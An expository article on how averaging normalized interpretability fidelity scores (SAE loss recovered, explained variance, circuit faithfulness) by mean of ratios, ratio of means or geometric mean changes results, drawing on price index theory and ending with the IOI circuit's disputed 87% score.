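# Averaging Normalized Interpretability Scores: What Price Index Theory Says About Means of Ratios, Ratios of Means and Geometric Means

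## Normalized fidelity scores and three ways to average them

A normalized fidelity score measures how much of a neural network's behaviour an explanation of the network reproduces. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use it to judge simplified accounts of parts of a network. By convention, a score of 1 means that the account works as well as the original part, and a score of 0 means that it works no better than having nothing in that part's place. Researchers usually compute the score on many pieces of text, often at several places in a network and for more than one network, and then publish an average. That average can be a mean of ratios, a ratio of means or a geometric mean, and the choice sometimes determines which of two explanations scores higher.

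Most of this work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The logits determine each token's probability. The model has a stack of layers between its input and output, and the lists of numbers passed between layers are its activations. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The model's loss on a text, or cross-entropy, is low when the model assigned high probability to the tokens that came next.

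### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and ablation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that approximates the activations at one place in a model as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. In the standard version, described by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *SAEBench*, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ = Vh + c, where the columns of the matrix V are the dictionary entries. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes large values in h, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, or feature, will then represent something a person can recognize, such as a plural subject. In practice, the reconstruction is imperfect. Marks, Rager and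 colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model, with dictionaries 64 times as long as the activations, and still lost between 1% and 15% of the variance.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a task. Subject–verb agreement is a common test case. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb must be "does", so the model has to keep track of a singular subject past a plural noun. Marks and colleagues found that circuits of fewer than 100 nodes, built from SAE features, accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on such sentences, while it took about 1,500 ordinary neurons to account for half. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) read the neurons off at a different point inside the MLP, selected them with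 a better method, and got near-perfect results with only about 200 neurons in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Both groups measured performance with an averaged, normalized score.

Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means running the model while overwriting some of its activations to delete the information in them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the usual replacement values. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the component's value on a different prompt. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its normal operating conditions. They also delete only the information that varies across the dataset, so a circuit for picking the right name need not include the components that determine that the next word should be a name.

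Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. They test an SAE by replacing the original activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and running the rest of the model. In both cases, they also need an ablation baseline, which is the model's result when the part under study is removed.

### Why the raw numbers need a scale

Suppose an SAE raises a model's loss by 0.01. Whether that is good depends on how much the loss would rise if the activations it reconstructs were set to zero. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) gives the relevant figures for Gemma-7B, a Google model whose loss on the test text was 2.5426. At layer 13, zeroing the MLP output raised the loss by only 0.045, zeroing the attention output raised it by 0.014, and zeroing the residual stream raised it by 27.8. An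 SAE that raises the loss by 0.01 therefore preserves 78% of the MLP output's contribution, 29% of the attention output's or 99.96% of the residual stream's, depending on which one it reconstructs.

Dividing by the damage from ablation gives the result a scale with fixed ends, but it does not make scores from different places in a network comparable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that SAEs on the residual stream tend to score much higher than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, simply because the denominator is much larger for the residual stream. They thought the raw rise in loss might be more informative for comparisons between places.

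### Loss recovered, explained variance and circuit faithfulness

Loss recovered is the normalized score for an SAE when the result of interest is the model's loss. The researcher runs the model three times on the same text: intact, with loss L_orig; with the SAE's reconstruction in place, with loss L_SAE; and with the activations at that place set to zero, with loss L_zero. Then

loss recovered = (L_SAE − L_zero) / (L_orig − L_zero).

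L_zero is normally the highest of the three losses, so both differences are negative. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reverses both differences, giving (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_orig), which has the same value but is easier to read because both differences are positive. The denominator is the increase in loss from zeroing, and the numerator is the part of that increase that the reconstruction undoes.

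Scores can exceed 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found such scores at the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B and traced them to a mismatch between their dataset and the text Google had trained the model on. On their data, even replacing that output with its average lowered the loss.

Explained variance compares activations directly, without running the rest of the model. It starts from the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

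FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. An FVU of 0 is a perfect copy and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing x̄. As *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes, a bad enough SAE can exceed 1, and then its explained variance is negative. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports explained variance and loss recovered side by side for the same SAEs. The two can part ways, because a small error in a direction that later layers rely on may do more harm than a large error elsewhere.

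For circuits the standard score is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here N is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, ∅ is the network with every component ablated, and m is a measure of performance. A popular m is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one ("does" minus "do"). Marks and colleagues used this formula with m averaged over the dataset. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) preferred it to the plain difference between circuit and model because a score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the performance and a score of 1 means it matches the full network's logit difference. A score above 1 means the circuit exceeds the full network's logit difference, and a negative score means it does worse than the fully ablated network.

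Loss recovered and circuit faithfulness are the same formula in different clothes. Call the difference between the intact model's result and the ablation baseline the full gap, d. Call the difference between the result with the explanation in place and the ablation baseline the recovered gap, a. The fidelity score is then

f = a/d.

For loss recovered, d = L_zero − L_orig and a = L_zero − L_SAE, with signs chosen so that both are normally positive. For a circuit, d = m(N) − m(∅) and a = m(C) − m(∅). Explained variance is written as one minus the ratio of error to total, which equals (total − error)/total. This also has the form a/d, with the constant guess x̄ in place of the ablation baseline.

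### Three formulas for the average

Now let there be n items. An item is one unit in the average, for instance one prompt, and item i has its own full gap dᵢ, recovered gap aᵢ and score fᵢ. The three averages are:

mean of ratios = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

ratio of means = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

geometric mean = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Economists, who average price changes with the same formulas, call them the Carli, Dutot and Jevons indexes respectively.

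The ratio of means looks as if it had skipped the individual scores, but they are still in there. Since aᵢ = dᵢfᵢ,

ratio of means = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, where wᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + … + dₙ).

The ratio of means is an average of the scores weighted by the full gaps, so an item with twice the gap counts twice as much. The mean of ratios weights every item equally. The geometric mean also weights items equally, but it averages the logarithms of the scores, so doubling one score and halving another does not change it. It works as intended only when all the scores are positive. All three formulas return the common score when every item has the same score. The mean of ratios and the ratio of means are also equal when every item has the same full gap.

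Weights of this sort can hide a lot. The FVU above is a ratio of averages, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out what follows when a single direction holds nearly all of the variance in the activations. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

FVU (total) = w × FVU (along the direction) + (1 − w) × FVU (everywhere else).

In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.9%. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained copied the dominant direction almost exactly, so they explained 99.96% of the variance overall while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. An unweighted average over the two parts would have given an explained variance of about 83.5%. Both figures are correct, but the 99.96% describes total squared error and tells a reader almost nothing about how well the SAE captures the many smaller directions.

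### Three prompts, worked through

Take one circuit and three prompts, with these gaps:

| Prompt | Full gap d | Recovered gap a | Score f = a/d | Weight in the ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.028 |

The ratio of means is 6.2/7.2 = 0.86. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0, which is 1.24. The mean of ratios is 4.6/3 = 1.53. All three formulas would give 0.8 for the first two prompts alone. Adding the third raises the ratio of means by 0.06, the geometric mean by 0.44 and the mean of ratios by 0.73. The circuit therefore recovers 86%, 124% or 153% of the model's behaviour, depending on the formula.

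Prompt 3 has by far the worst score, 3.0, even though the circuit's result is closest to the model's on that prompt. They differ by 0.4, compared with 0.8 on prompt 1 and 0.6 on prompt 2. The score is so bad because the model's result is barely different from the baseline.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports this behaviour in real circuits. It scores individual prompts by |1 − f|, so 0 is best. On one sentence template of the agreement task in GPT-2 small, most prompts scored well, but one scored about 20. The extreme scores usually occurred on prompts with full gaps close to zero, although the raw distance between circuit and model tended to be smaller when the gap was small. The paper therefore recommends the ratio of means for whole datasets, because it is more lenient on prompts with small gaps.

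Summing before dividing helps only if the summed gap is reasonably large. In one set of 200 prompts in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the fully ablated version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored almost the same as the intact model, so the summed gap was small. The study drew pairs of random resamples from each prompt set and compared their faithfulness scores. For this set, the 95th percentile of the difference within a pair was roughly 122 percentage points, which makes the score too unstable to be evidence about the circuit.

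The ratio of means can also favor the less faithful circuit. A rival circuit with recovered gaps of 3.2, 2.4 and 0.16 would equal the first circuit on prompts 1 and 2 and do much better on prompt 3, where it would miss the model's result by 0.04 instead of 0.4. It would score 0.8 on every prompt and therefore 0.8 by all three formulas. If closer to 1 is better, the ratio of means still ranks the first circuit higher, at 0.86, because its overshoot on prompt 3 offsets part of its shortfall on the other two. The geometric mean and the mean of ratios rank the rival higher, because its score is 0.2 away from 1, while the first circuit's is 0.24 away by the geometric mean and 0.53 away by the mean of ratios. Miller and colleagues raise the same concern about published circuits, some of which match the model on average while scoring far above 100% or below zero on individual prompts.

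### From tokens up to models

The items being averaged can be tokens, prompts or whole tasks, and tokens are the smallest in common use. A model's loss on a text is already an average over tokens, so anyone who computes loss recovered from average losses, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did, takes a ratio of means over tokens, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. Arora and colleagues write faithfulness as one average over the dataset divided by another, which is a ratio of means over prompts. They evaluated each of four versions of the agreement task on 40 held-out pairs of sentences, then plotted faithfulness averaged over the four tasks. This average gives each task equal weight, so the published curve is a mean of ratios over tasks, where each ratio is itself a ratio of means over prompts.

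Researchers also average over layers. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that a single dictionary for four blocks of an image-generating network has an FVU of 0.400 averaged over the four, compared with 0.492 for separate SAEs trained block by block. The choice of formula can make a large difference when the items are layers. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss by 0.23 in layer 6, by 0.045 in layer 13, by 0.15 in layer 20 and by 23.6 in layer 27. A mean of ratios over those four layers would give each a quarter of the weight, while a ratio of means would give layer 27 about 98%, making the result nearly equal to that layer's score.

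The highest levels of averaging are datasets and whole models, and their gaps differ too. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through the network raises the loss by 27.8 for Gemma-7B and by 9.7 for Pythia-2.8B, so a ratio of means over the two models would weight Gemma almost three times as heavily, which is hard to justify. Within a single text, though, a researcher may want this kind of weighting, because tokens on which ablation makes no difference provide little information about the part under study. A published score usually involves averaging at several of these levels, and researchers have to choose a formula at each one.

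## Price index formulas and the tests they are judged by

Statistical offices that measure inflation also have to average ratios, and economists have been proposing formulas for this since the eighteenth century. The offices calculate their averages in stages. In Britain, the lowest stage covers a single narrow item, such as an 800 g white unsliced loaf sold in the south-east of England (Levell 2014, *Is the Carli index flawed?*). Price collectors record the loaf's price in a sample of shops and return to the same shops in later months. At the higher stages (bread, then food), statisticians know roughly how much households spend on each category and can weight by spending. At the lowest stage, they usually have only the shops' prices on two dates and don't know how many loaves each shop sells.

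An elementary price index is a formula that turns the two lists into a single number for the overall change. Diewert (2021), in *Elementary Indexes*, assumes that the lists match perfectly, so that every price in one period has a partner for the same product in the same shop in the other. Let p⁰ᵢ be the price of product i in the earlier, or base, period and p¹ᵢ its current price. Their ratio, rᵢ = p¹ᵢ/p⁰ᵢ, is the product's price relative. Five formulas are in the running:

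Dutot = (p¹₁ + … + p¹ₙ) / (p⁰₁ + … + p⁰ₙ)

Carli = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

Jevons = (r₁ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic = n / (1/r₁ + … + 1/rₙ)

Carruthers–Sellwood–Ward–Dalén (CSWD) = √(Carli × harmonic)

Diewert dates the Dutot formula to 1738, Carli to 1764 and Jevons to 1865. Jevons also mentioned the harmonic formula in passing, and Coggeshall took it up in 1887. Irving Fisher listed the CSWD formula as number 101 in 1922, but it is named after the people who proposed it again in 1980 and 1992. The Jevons index is never below the harmonic index or above the Carli index, and the three are equal only when every price changes in the same proportion. The Dutot index has no fixed place in that order.

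### From prices to fidelity scores

The price formulas become averages of fidelity scores once the terms are exchanged:

| Prices | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Product in a particular shop | Item, such as a prompt |
| Base price, p⁰ | Full gap, d |
| Current price, p¹ | Recovered gap, a |
| Price relative, r = p¹/p⁰ | Fidelity score, f = a/d |
| Price index | Average score |
| Index of 1: no overall change | Average of 1: full recovery |

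A loaf whose price falls from £4 to £3.20 has a price ratio of 0.8, the same ratio as the first prompt in the earlier worked example, where the circuit recovered 3.2 of a full gap of 4. Across that example's three prompts, the harmonic formula gives 1.06 and CSWD gives 1.27, which is close to the geometric mean of 1.24.

The base period corresponds to the intact model and the current period to the explanation. A third period would be a second explanation, tested on the same prompts against the same ablation baseline. The tests below rely on prices being positive, so for now the gaps are assumed to be positive too. No published work seems to have applied these tests to interpretability scores, so the interpretations for fidelity here are original analysis, not established practice.

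### The tests

Economists who follow the test approach list properties that a price index should have and check which formulas have them. Eight of these properties matter here.

| Test | For prices | For fidelity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | If no price changes, the index is 1. | An explanation that matches the model on every item scores 1. |
| Monotonicity | Raising any current price raises the index, and raising any base price lowers it. | Recovering more on any item raises the average, and a larger full gap with the same recovery lowers it. |
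| Proportionality | If every price changes by the same factor, the index equals that factor. | An explanation that recovers 80% on every item scores 0.8. |
| Mean value | The index lies between the smallest and largest price relatives. | The average lies between the lowest and highest item scores. |
| Commensurability | Changing one product's unit of measurement leaves the index unchanged. | Multiplying both gaps of one item by the same number leaves the average unchanged. |
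| Time reversal | Swapping the two periods turns the index into its reciprocal. | Scoring the model against the explanation gives the reciprocal of the usual score. |
| Circularity | Indexes for successive periods multiply to the index for the whole span. | A circuit's score against the model, times a smaller circuit's score against that circuit, equals the smaller circuit's score against the model. |
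| Price bouncing | If shops exchange prices and then change back, the chained index ends at 1. | If recovered gaps trade places between items and then return, the chained average ends at 1. |

To chain an index is to multiply its values for successive periods, as in the circularity test. Levell ran the five formulas through fourteen tests in all, with these results:

| Test | Carli | Dutot | Jevons | Harmonic | CSWD |
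|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity, identity, monotonicity (current and base prices), linear homogeneity, homogeneity of degree −1, proportionality, dimensionality, mean value, commodity reversal | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Commensurability | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| Time reversal | **fail** | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Circularity | **fail** | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
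| Price bouncing | **fail** | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

In the first row, linear homogeneity means that doubling all the current prices doubles the index, and homogeneity of degree −1 means that doubling all the base prices halves it. Dimensionality means that the index stays the same if everything is priced in pence instead of pounds, and commodity reversal means that it stays the same if the products are reordered.

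Monotonicity causes no trouble for prices, because no price level is the right one and a higher price can always raise the index. It fits fidelity scores less well because they have a target of 1. On the third prompt of the worked example, the circuit recovered 0.6 against a full gap of 0.2, which gives a score of 3. If it recovered 0.8, the score would be 4 and the circuit would be further from the model, but all five averages would go up. Any formula that passes the test therefore rises with overshoot. This is a limitation of averaging f at all, so it does not help to choose among the five.

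Levell illustrates commensurability with gloves. If a statistician prices a pair of gloves instead of a single glove, the product's price doubles in both periods and its price relative stays the same. The Dutot index still changes, because it averages price relatives weighted by base prices, and the gloves now carry twice the weight. The ratio of means has the same property because it weights items by their full gaps. Whether that is a fault depends on whether different items' gaps share a natural unit.

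Circularity matters for a calculation that interpretability researchers might well want to do. Suppose a researcher puts a sparse autoencoder into a model and then finds a circuit made of its features. On two prompts, each with a full gap of 1, the autoencoder alone recovers 1 on the first and 0.6 on the second. With the circuit as well, recovery is 0.6 on both prompts, so the circuit scores 0.6 and 1 relative to the autoencoder.

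The mean of ratios gives the autoencoder 0.8 against the model and the circuit 0.8 against the autoencoder. These multiply to 0.64, but the circuit's direct score against the model is 0.6. The geometric mean gives √0.6, or about 0.775, at each step, so the product is 0.6, as it should be. The ratio of means gives 0.8 for the first step and 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 for the second, which also multiply to 0.6.

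### Two shops that swap prices

The best-known complaint against the Carli index concerns prices that change and then return to their original levels. In Levell's example, two shops sell the same good for 1 and 1.25. They swap prices in the next period and swap back in the period after that.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in shop A | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | |
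| Price in shop B | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | |
| Carli, from the previous period | | 1.025 | 1.025 | 1.0506 |
| Harmonic, from the previous period | | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Dutot, Jevons and CSWD, from the previous period | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In each step, one price relative is 1.25 and the other is 0.8. A rise from 1 to 1.25 is 25% and the fall back to 1 is 20%, so the average of the two changes is positive even though they cancel. The chained Carli index uses this average, so it is 5.06% higher after two steps, when every price is back where it started. The chained harmonic index is 4.8% lower. The chained Jevons index is unchanged because it uses the geometric mean, and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

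The error is always in the same direction. The backward Carli index is the average of the reciprocals of the price relatives, which is the reciprocal of the harmonic index. The forward Carli index times the backward one therefore equals Carli divided by harmonic, which is above 1 unless all the price relatives are equal. Fisher called this bias, meaning a foreseeable tendency to err in one direction. In statistics, bias means instead that an estimate differs on average from the true value.

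Suppose the full gaps on two prompts are 1 and 1.25, and a circuit recovers 1.25 and 1. The mean of ratios puts the circuit 2.5% above the model, but it also puts the model 2.5% above the circuit if the model is scored against the circuit instead.

### Why circularity points to the geometric mean

Writers on index theory often separate axioms, which any reasonable index must satisfy, from tests, which are desirable but may conflict with one another. *The axiomatic approach*, part of a course on price indexes, makes this distinction. A companion page, *Motivating the Jevons and Laspeyres indices*, gives a theorem from a 1995 paper by Bert Balk: a price index satisfies five basic axioms and the circularity test if and only if it is a weighted geometric mean of the price relatives, with weights that sum to 1 and stay constant over time.

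P(p⁰, p¹) denotes the index from one list of prices, p⁰, to another, p¹, with no quantities involved.

1. Let f(p) be the index from a list of ones to the list p. By circularity, going from ones to p⁰ and then on to p¹ must give the same result as going straight to p¹. So P(p⁰, p¹) = f(p¹)/f(p⁰).
2. Now let every base price be 1 and let the current prices be p. Multiply both prices of each product by a factor λᵢ of its own. By commensurability, the index stays the same, so f(λp)/f(λ) = f(p), or f(λp) = f(λ) × f(p), where λp is the list of the products λᵢpᵢ.
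3. By monotonicity, f rises with every price. The only such functions that satisfy the equation in step 2 have the form f(p) = p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ, with positive weights w.
4. By proportionality, multiplying all prices by the same number must multiply f by that number, so the weights add up to 1.

If the order of the products also makes no difference, every weight is 1/n and the Jevons index is the only one left.

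The commensurability axiom excludes the Dutot index at step 2. Its f is the ordinary average price, and the average of λᵢpᵢ is generally not the average of the λᵢ times the average of the pᵢ. Without commensurability, the Dutot index, which is the ratio of means, would be a candidate again, since it passes circularity and every other test in Levell's table. The Carli, harmonic and CSWD indexes would still be excluded because they fail circularity.

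The theorem allows unequal weights as long as they do not depend on the gaps. A researcher could weight common prompts more heavily than rare ones in a geometric mean and still pass. The result would no longer hold if the researcher weighted the logarithm of each score by its full gap.

According to *An impossibility result*, from the same course, no price index can satisfy identity, circularity and the product test together. The product test requires a price index and its matching quantity index to multiply to the change in total spending. *Motivating the Jevons and Laspeyres indices* connects this result to the practice of statistical offices, which tend to use geometric formulas at the lowest level of aggregation, where they may need to chain indices, and arithmetic formulas at higher levels, where they need to adjust total spending for inflation. Fidelity scores have no quantities, but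 there is a similar reason to use the ratio of means, since it is the only one of the averages that always gives the total recovered gap when multiplied by the total full gap.

### The formula effect in British inflation

The choice between Carli and Jevons has affected large sums of money in Britain. The Retail Prices Index (RPI) is the country's older main measure of inflation. By Levell's figures, it used Carli for 27% of its content, Dutot for 29%, and known weights for the rest. The newer Consumer Prices Index (CPI) used Jevons for 63% of its content and did not use Carli. In March 2013 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) began publishing RPIJ, a version of the RPI that differed only in using Jevons instead of Carli. From 1998 to 2013, RPI inflation averaged 2.9% a year, while RPIJ inflation would have averaged 2.5%. At those rates, a £100 payment would grow over fifteen years to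 about £154 under the RPI and £145 under RPIJ.

Statisticians call the part of the difference between the RPI and the CPI that comes from these formulas the formula effect. According to Leyland (2024), in *Elementary Index Formulae*, it jumped in 2010 because the ONS changed its rules for collecting clothing prices and let collectors include goods on sale in January, the base month. The share of sale prices in the January clothing sample rose from around 12% to 22% in 2011. When a sale ended, the garment's price relative rose sharply because its base price was low, and the Carli index reflected the full increase. Dividing by a small full gap can inflate a normalized score in the same way. By 2012 the formula effect on clothing averaged 6 percentage points. The ONS had not tested the change beforehand because it considered it so minor.

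Leyland's illustration has four products. Between January and March, the price of one rises from 1 to 6, another stays at 5.5, a third stays at 6, and the last rises from 4.5 to 4.8. The Carli index is 2.27, the Jevons index is 1.59 and the Dutot index is 1.31. The corresponding averages of normalized scores fell in the same order when a prompt with a tiny full gap was added to two ordinary ones.

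Over 400 people answered a public consultation on the RPI in 2012, and an overwhelming majority wanted to keep it unchanged. The National Statistician did so, and in 2013 the index lost its status as an accredited statistic, partly because it used the Carli formula. Payments on many pensions, student loans and government bonds are still tied to the RPI. Leyland, in *The Retail Prices Index, Student Loans and the future of household measures*, traces the deadlock to a clause in inflation-linked bonds issued between 1981 and 2002, which let investors demand immediate repayment if a fundamental change to the RPI hurt them. The last of those bonds matures in 2030.

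The RPI therefore continues to use Carli and Dutot. In its 2026 guide *Calculating the Retail Prices Index*, the ONS estimates that arithmetic formulas raised the RPI's annual rate by about 0.6 percentage points on average between 2006 and 2018, relative to CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs. The UK Statistics Authority plans to bring CPIH's methods into the RPI in February 2030. In *The long run difference between RPI and CPI inflation* (2024), the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's fiscal forecaster, expects this change to reduce the long-run gap between RPI and CPI inflation from 0.9 to 0.4 percentage points. Leyland's objection, which does not concern averaging formulas, is that the CPI and CPIH suit monetary policy better than they suit measuring inflation as households experience it.

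The Carli formula has nearly disappeared from consumer price indexes elsewhere. A 2012 ONS survey found that 17 European Union countries used Jevons, eight used Dutot, and three used both, including the UK in its CPI. Better data are also reducing the number of cases where the choice of formula is disputed. Since February 2026, as the ONS set out in advance, British indexes have used supermarket scanner data, which include quantities sold, so statisticians can weight individual products properly. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of sales figures, so to weight prompts they would have to decide for themselves how much each one matters.

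### Which tests are binding

The Jevons index passes every test in Levell's table. This doesn't settle which formula is best, because economists disagree about which tests an index should pass, and the tests they agree on are mainly ones that all five formulas pass.

Fisher considered the time reversal test essential and condemned the Carli index for failing it. Diewert quotes Fisher's two reasons for requiring the test. First, any reason for calculating from the earlier period to the later one applies equally in the other direction. Second, the price of a single good passes the test. If sugar cost twice as much in 1918 as in 1913, it cost half as much in 1913 as in 1918. Diewert finds the argument persuasive, and when the ONS asked for his advice in 2012, he recommended dropping the Carli index from the RPI because of its upward bias under this test.

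Eichhorn and Voeller, whose work supplied many of the axioms in Levell's list, did not think a price index must "necessarily" pass time reversal or circularity. The conditions they called indisputable were monotonicity, linear homogeneity, identity and dimensionality. All five formulas meet those conditions, so on their view the tests do not determine which one to use. Levell prefers the Jevons index but concedes that fixing the Carli index's failure of time reversal would not make the whole RPI reversible, because the weighted formulas at its higher stages also fail the test. Diewert notes that commensurability is controversial at the elementary level. If the products are nearly identical, it makes sense to measure them all in the same unit, so there is no reason to rescale just one.

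Other critics doubt the whole method of judging formulas by tests. Leyland cites the economists Triplett and Reinsdorf, who argued that the choice of tests is arbitrary and strongly affects which formula wins. She also describes a little-known test that favors the Carli index. It requires the index for a full set of price quotes to equal the average of the indexes for two groups within it, weighted by the number of quotes in each group. Carli meets this requirement, while Dutot and Jevons generally do not. Jevons also passes if the two group results are combined with a weighted geometric mean, which shows how a test can favor one kind of average. Economists are still discussing which axioms to use. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, discusses an alternative to a framework proposed by another economist, O'Donnell.

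Leyland also thinks that critics of the RPI have mixed up two Carli indexes. The chained version compares each month with the month before and drifts upward, as in the two-shop example. The direct version compares each month with January and returns to exactly 1 when prices return to their January level. Britain uses only the direct version within each year. Most published fidelity scores are also direct, because researchers compare each explanation with the model itself, so the drift would appear only if someone multiplied scores along a chain.

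Fisher's case for time reversal is also somewhat weaker when applied to fidelity. The intact model is what is being explained, so there is good reason to use it as the base and little reason to use the explanation instead. The case is stronger when a researcher divides one method's recovered gaps by another's to see which method does better. Neither method is the natural base, and under the mean of ratios either could come out ahead, depending on which was the base.

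Price bouncing is the weakest of the disputed tests. Dalén's original version requires an index to stay the same when shops swap current prices with each other. Diewert called this version "suspect" because the same product in two different shops is not quite the same purchase, and an index should compare each price with the same shop's earlier price. Levell's milder version, in which the prices swap and then swap back, avoids this objection. But any formula that passes the time reversal test also passes this one, so it adds nothing to time reversal and should not persuade anyone who rejects that test.

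Diewert's objection is even stronger for fidelity scores, because an item's two gaps come from the same prompt and are only meaningful together. Suppose two prompts have full gaps of 1 and 4, and a circuit recovers 4 on the first and 1 on the second. It recovers four times the full gap on one prompt and a quarter of it on the other. Yet the ratio of means is 5/5 = 1 and the geometric mean is √(4 × 0.25) = 1, both perfect scores. The mean of ratios is 2.125, far enough from 1 to signal a problem. An average that passes Dalén's test ignores which recovered gap belongs to which prompt, which a measure of faithfulness should take into account.

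## How far the averages can differ: the disputed 87% score of a circuit

How much the averages differ depends on the data. The three prompts in the earlier worked example gave averages of 86%, 124% and 153%, but prompts with nearly equal scores would have given nearly the same average under every formula. Two relations known to price statisticians determine how far apart the averages are and which is higher. They also help with a dispute about one of the most studied circuits in language models. Its published score of 87% is a ratio of means, and the mean of ratios for the same circuit is substantially higher.

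### Two relations between the averages

The first relation links the ratio of means to the mean of ratios. It uses the covariance of the full gaps and the scores, cov(d, f), which is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. The covariance is positive if prompts with large gaps tend to have high scores, and negative if they tend to have low ones. Since every recovered gap is a = d × f,

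mean(a) = mean(d × f) = mean(d) × mean(f) + cov(d, f).

Dividing both sides by mean(d) turns the left side into the ratio of means, so

ratio of means − mean of ratios = cov(d, f) / mean(d).

This is exact. Levell gives the same result for prices: the Dutot index minus the Carli index equals the covariance of base prices and price relatives, divided by the average base price.

In the worked example, the full gaps are 4, 3 and 0.2, with an average of 2.4, and the scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 3.0, with an average of 1.533. The average product of gap and score is 2.067 and the product of the averages is 3.68, so the covariance is −1.613. Dividing by the average gap of 2.4 gives −0.67, which is the ratio of means (0.86) minus the mean of ratios (1.53). The third prompt, with the smallest gap and the highest score, accounts for two thirds of this difference.

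The relation can also be written with standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of spread:

ratio of means − mean of ratios = correlation of d and f × SD(d)/mean(d) × SD(f).

The difference is large only when all three factors are sizeable. If every prompt has the same full gap, or if the scores are uncorrelated with the gaps, the two averages are equal no matter how much the scores vary.

The second relation concerns the mean of ratios and the geometric mean. Let m be the mean of ratios and write each score as m(1 + e), where e is its relative deviation from m. The logarithm of the geometric mean is then log m plus the average of log(1 + e). For small deviations, log(1 + e) is about e − e²/2, and the deviations themselves average to zero. This leaves

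mean of ratios − geometric mean ≈ m × v/2,

where v is the relative variance of the scores, their variance divided by m². For scores of 0.8 and 1.0, the formula predicts a difference of 0.0056, and the true difference is also 0.0056. It is only a rough guide for the three prompts. Their relative variance is 0.457, so the predicted difference is 0.35, while the true difference is 0.29. The third score is almost twice the average, too far away for the approximation to work well.

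Levell uses this link to explain the 2010 jump in the British formula effect, saying that the new rules for clothing made the price relatives more variable and so widened the gap between the Carli and Jevons indexes.

The ratio of means can be higher or lower than the geometric mean. Dividing one by the other gives

ratio of means / geometric mean = [mean(a) / geometric mean of a] / [mean(d) / geometric mean of d].

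Each bracket equals 1 when all its gaps are equal and generally grows as they become more unequal. The ratio of means is therefore the lower of the two averages when the full gaps are more unequal, by this measure, than the recovered gaps. In the example, the brackets are 1.24 and 1.79, and 1.24/1.79 = 0.69, the same as 0.86/1.24.

### The circuit and its score

The disputed score comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 12 parallel attention heads in each layer. They looked for the heads that complete a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

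The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Other heads make the right answer less likely, and backup heads take over when the main copying heads are ablated. The circuit makes up 1.1% of the model's heads if each head is counted separately at each token position.

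To test the circuit, the team mean-ablated everything outside it, taking the averages from prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. They measured the logit difference between the right name and the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the intact model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's average differed from the model's by 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. The team concluded that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

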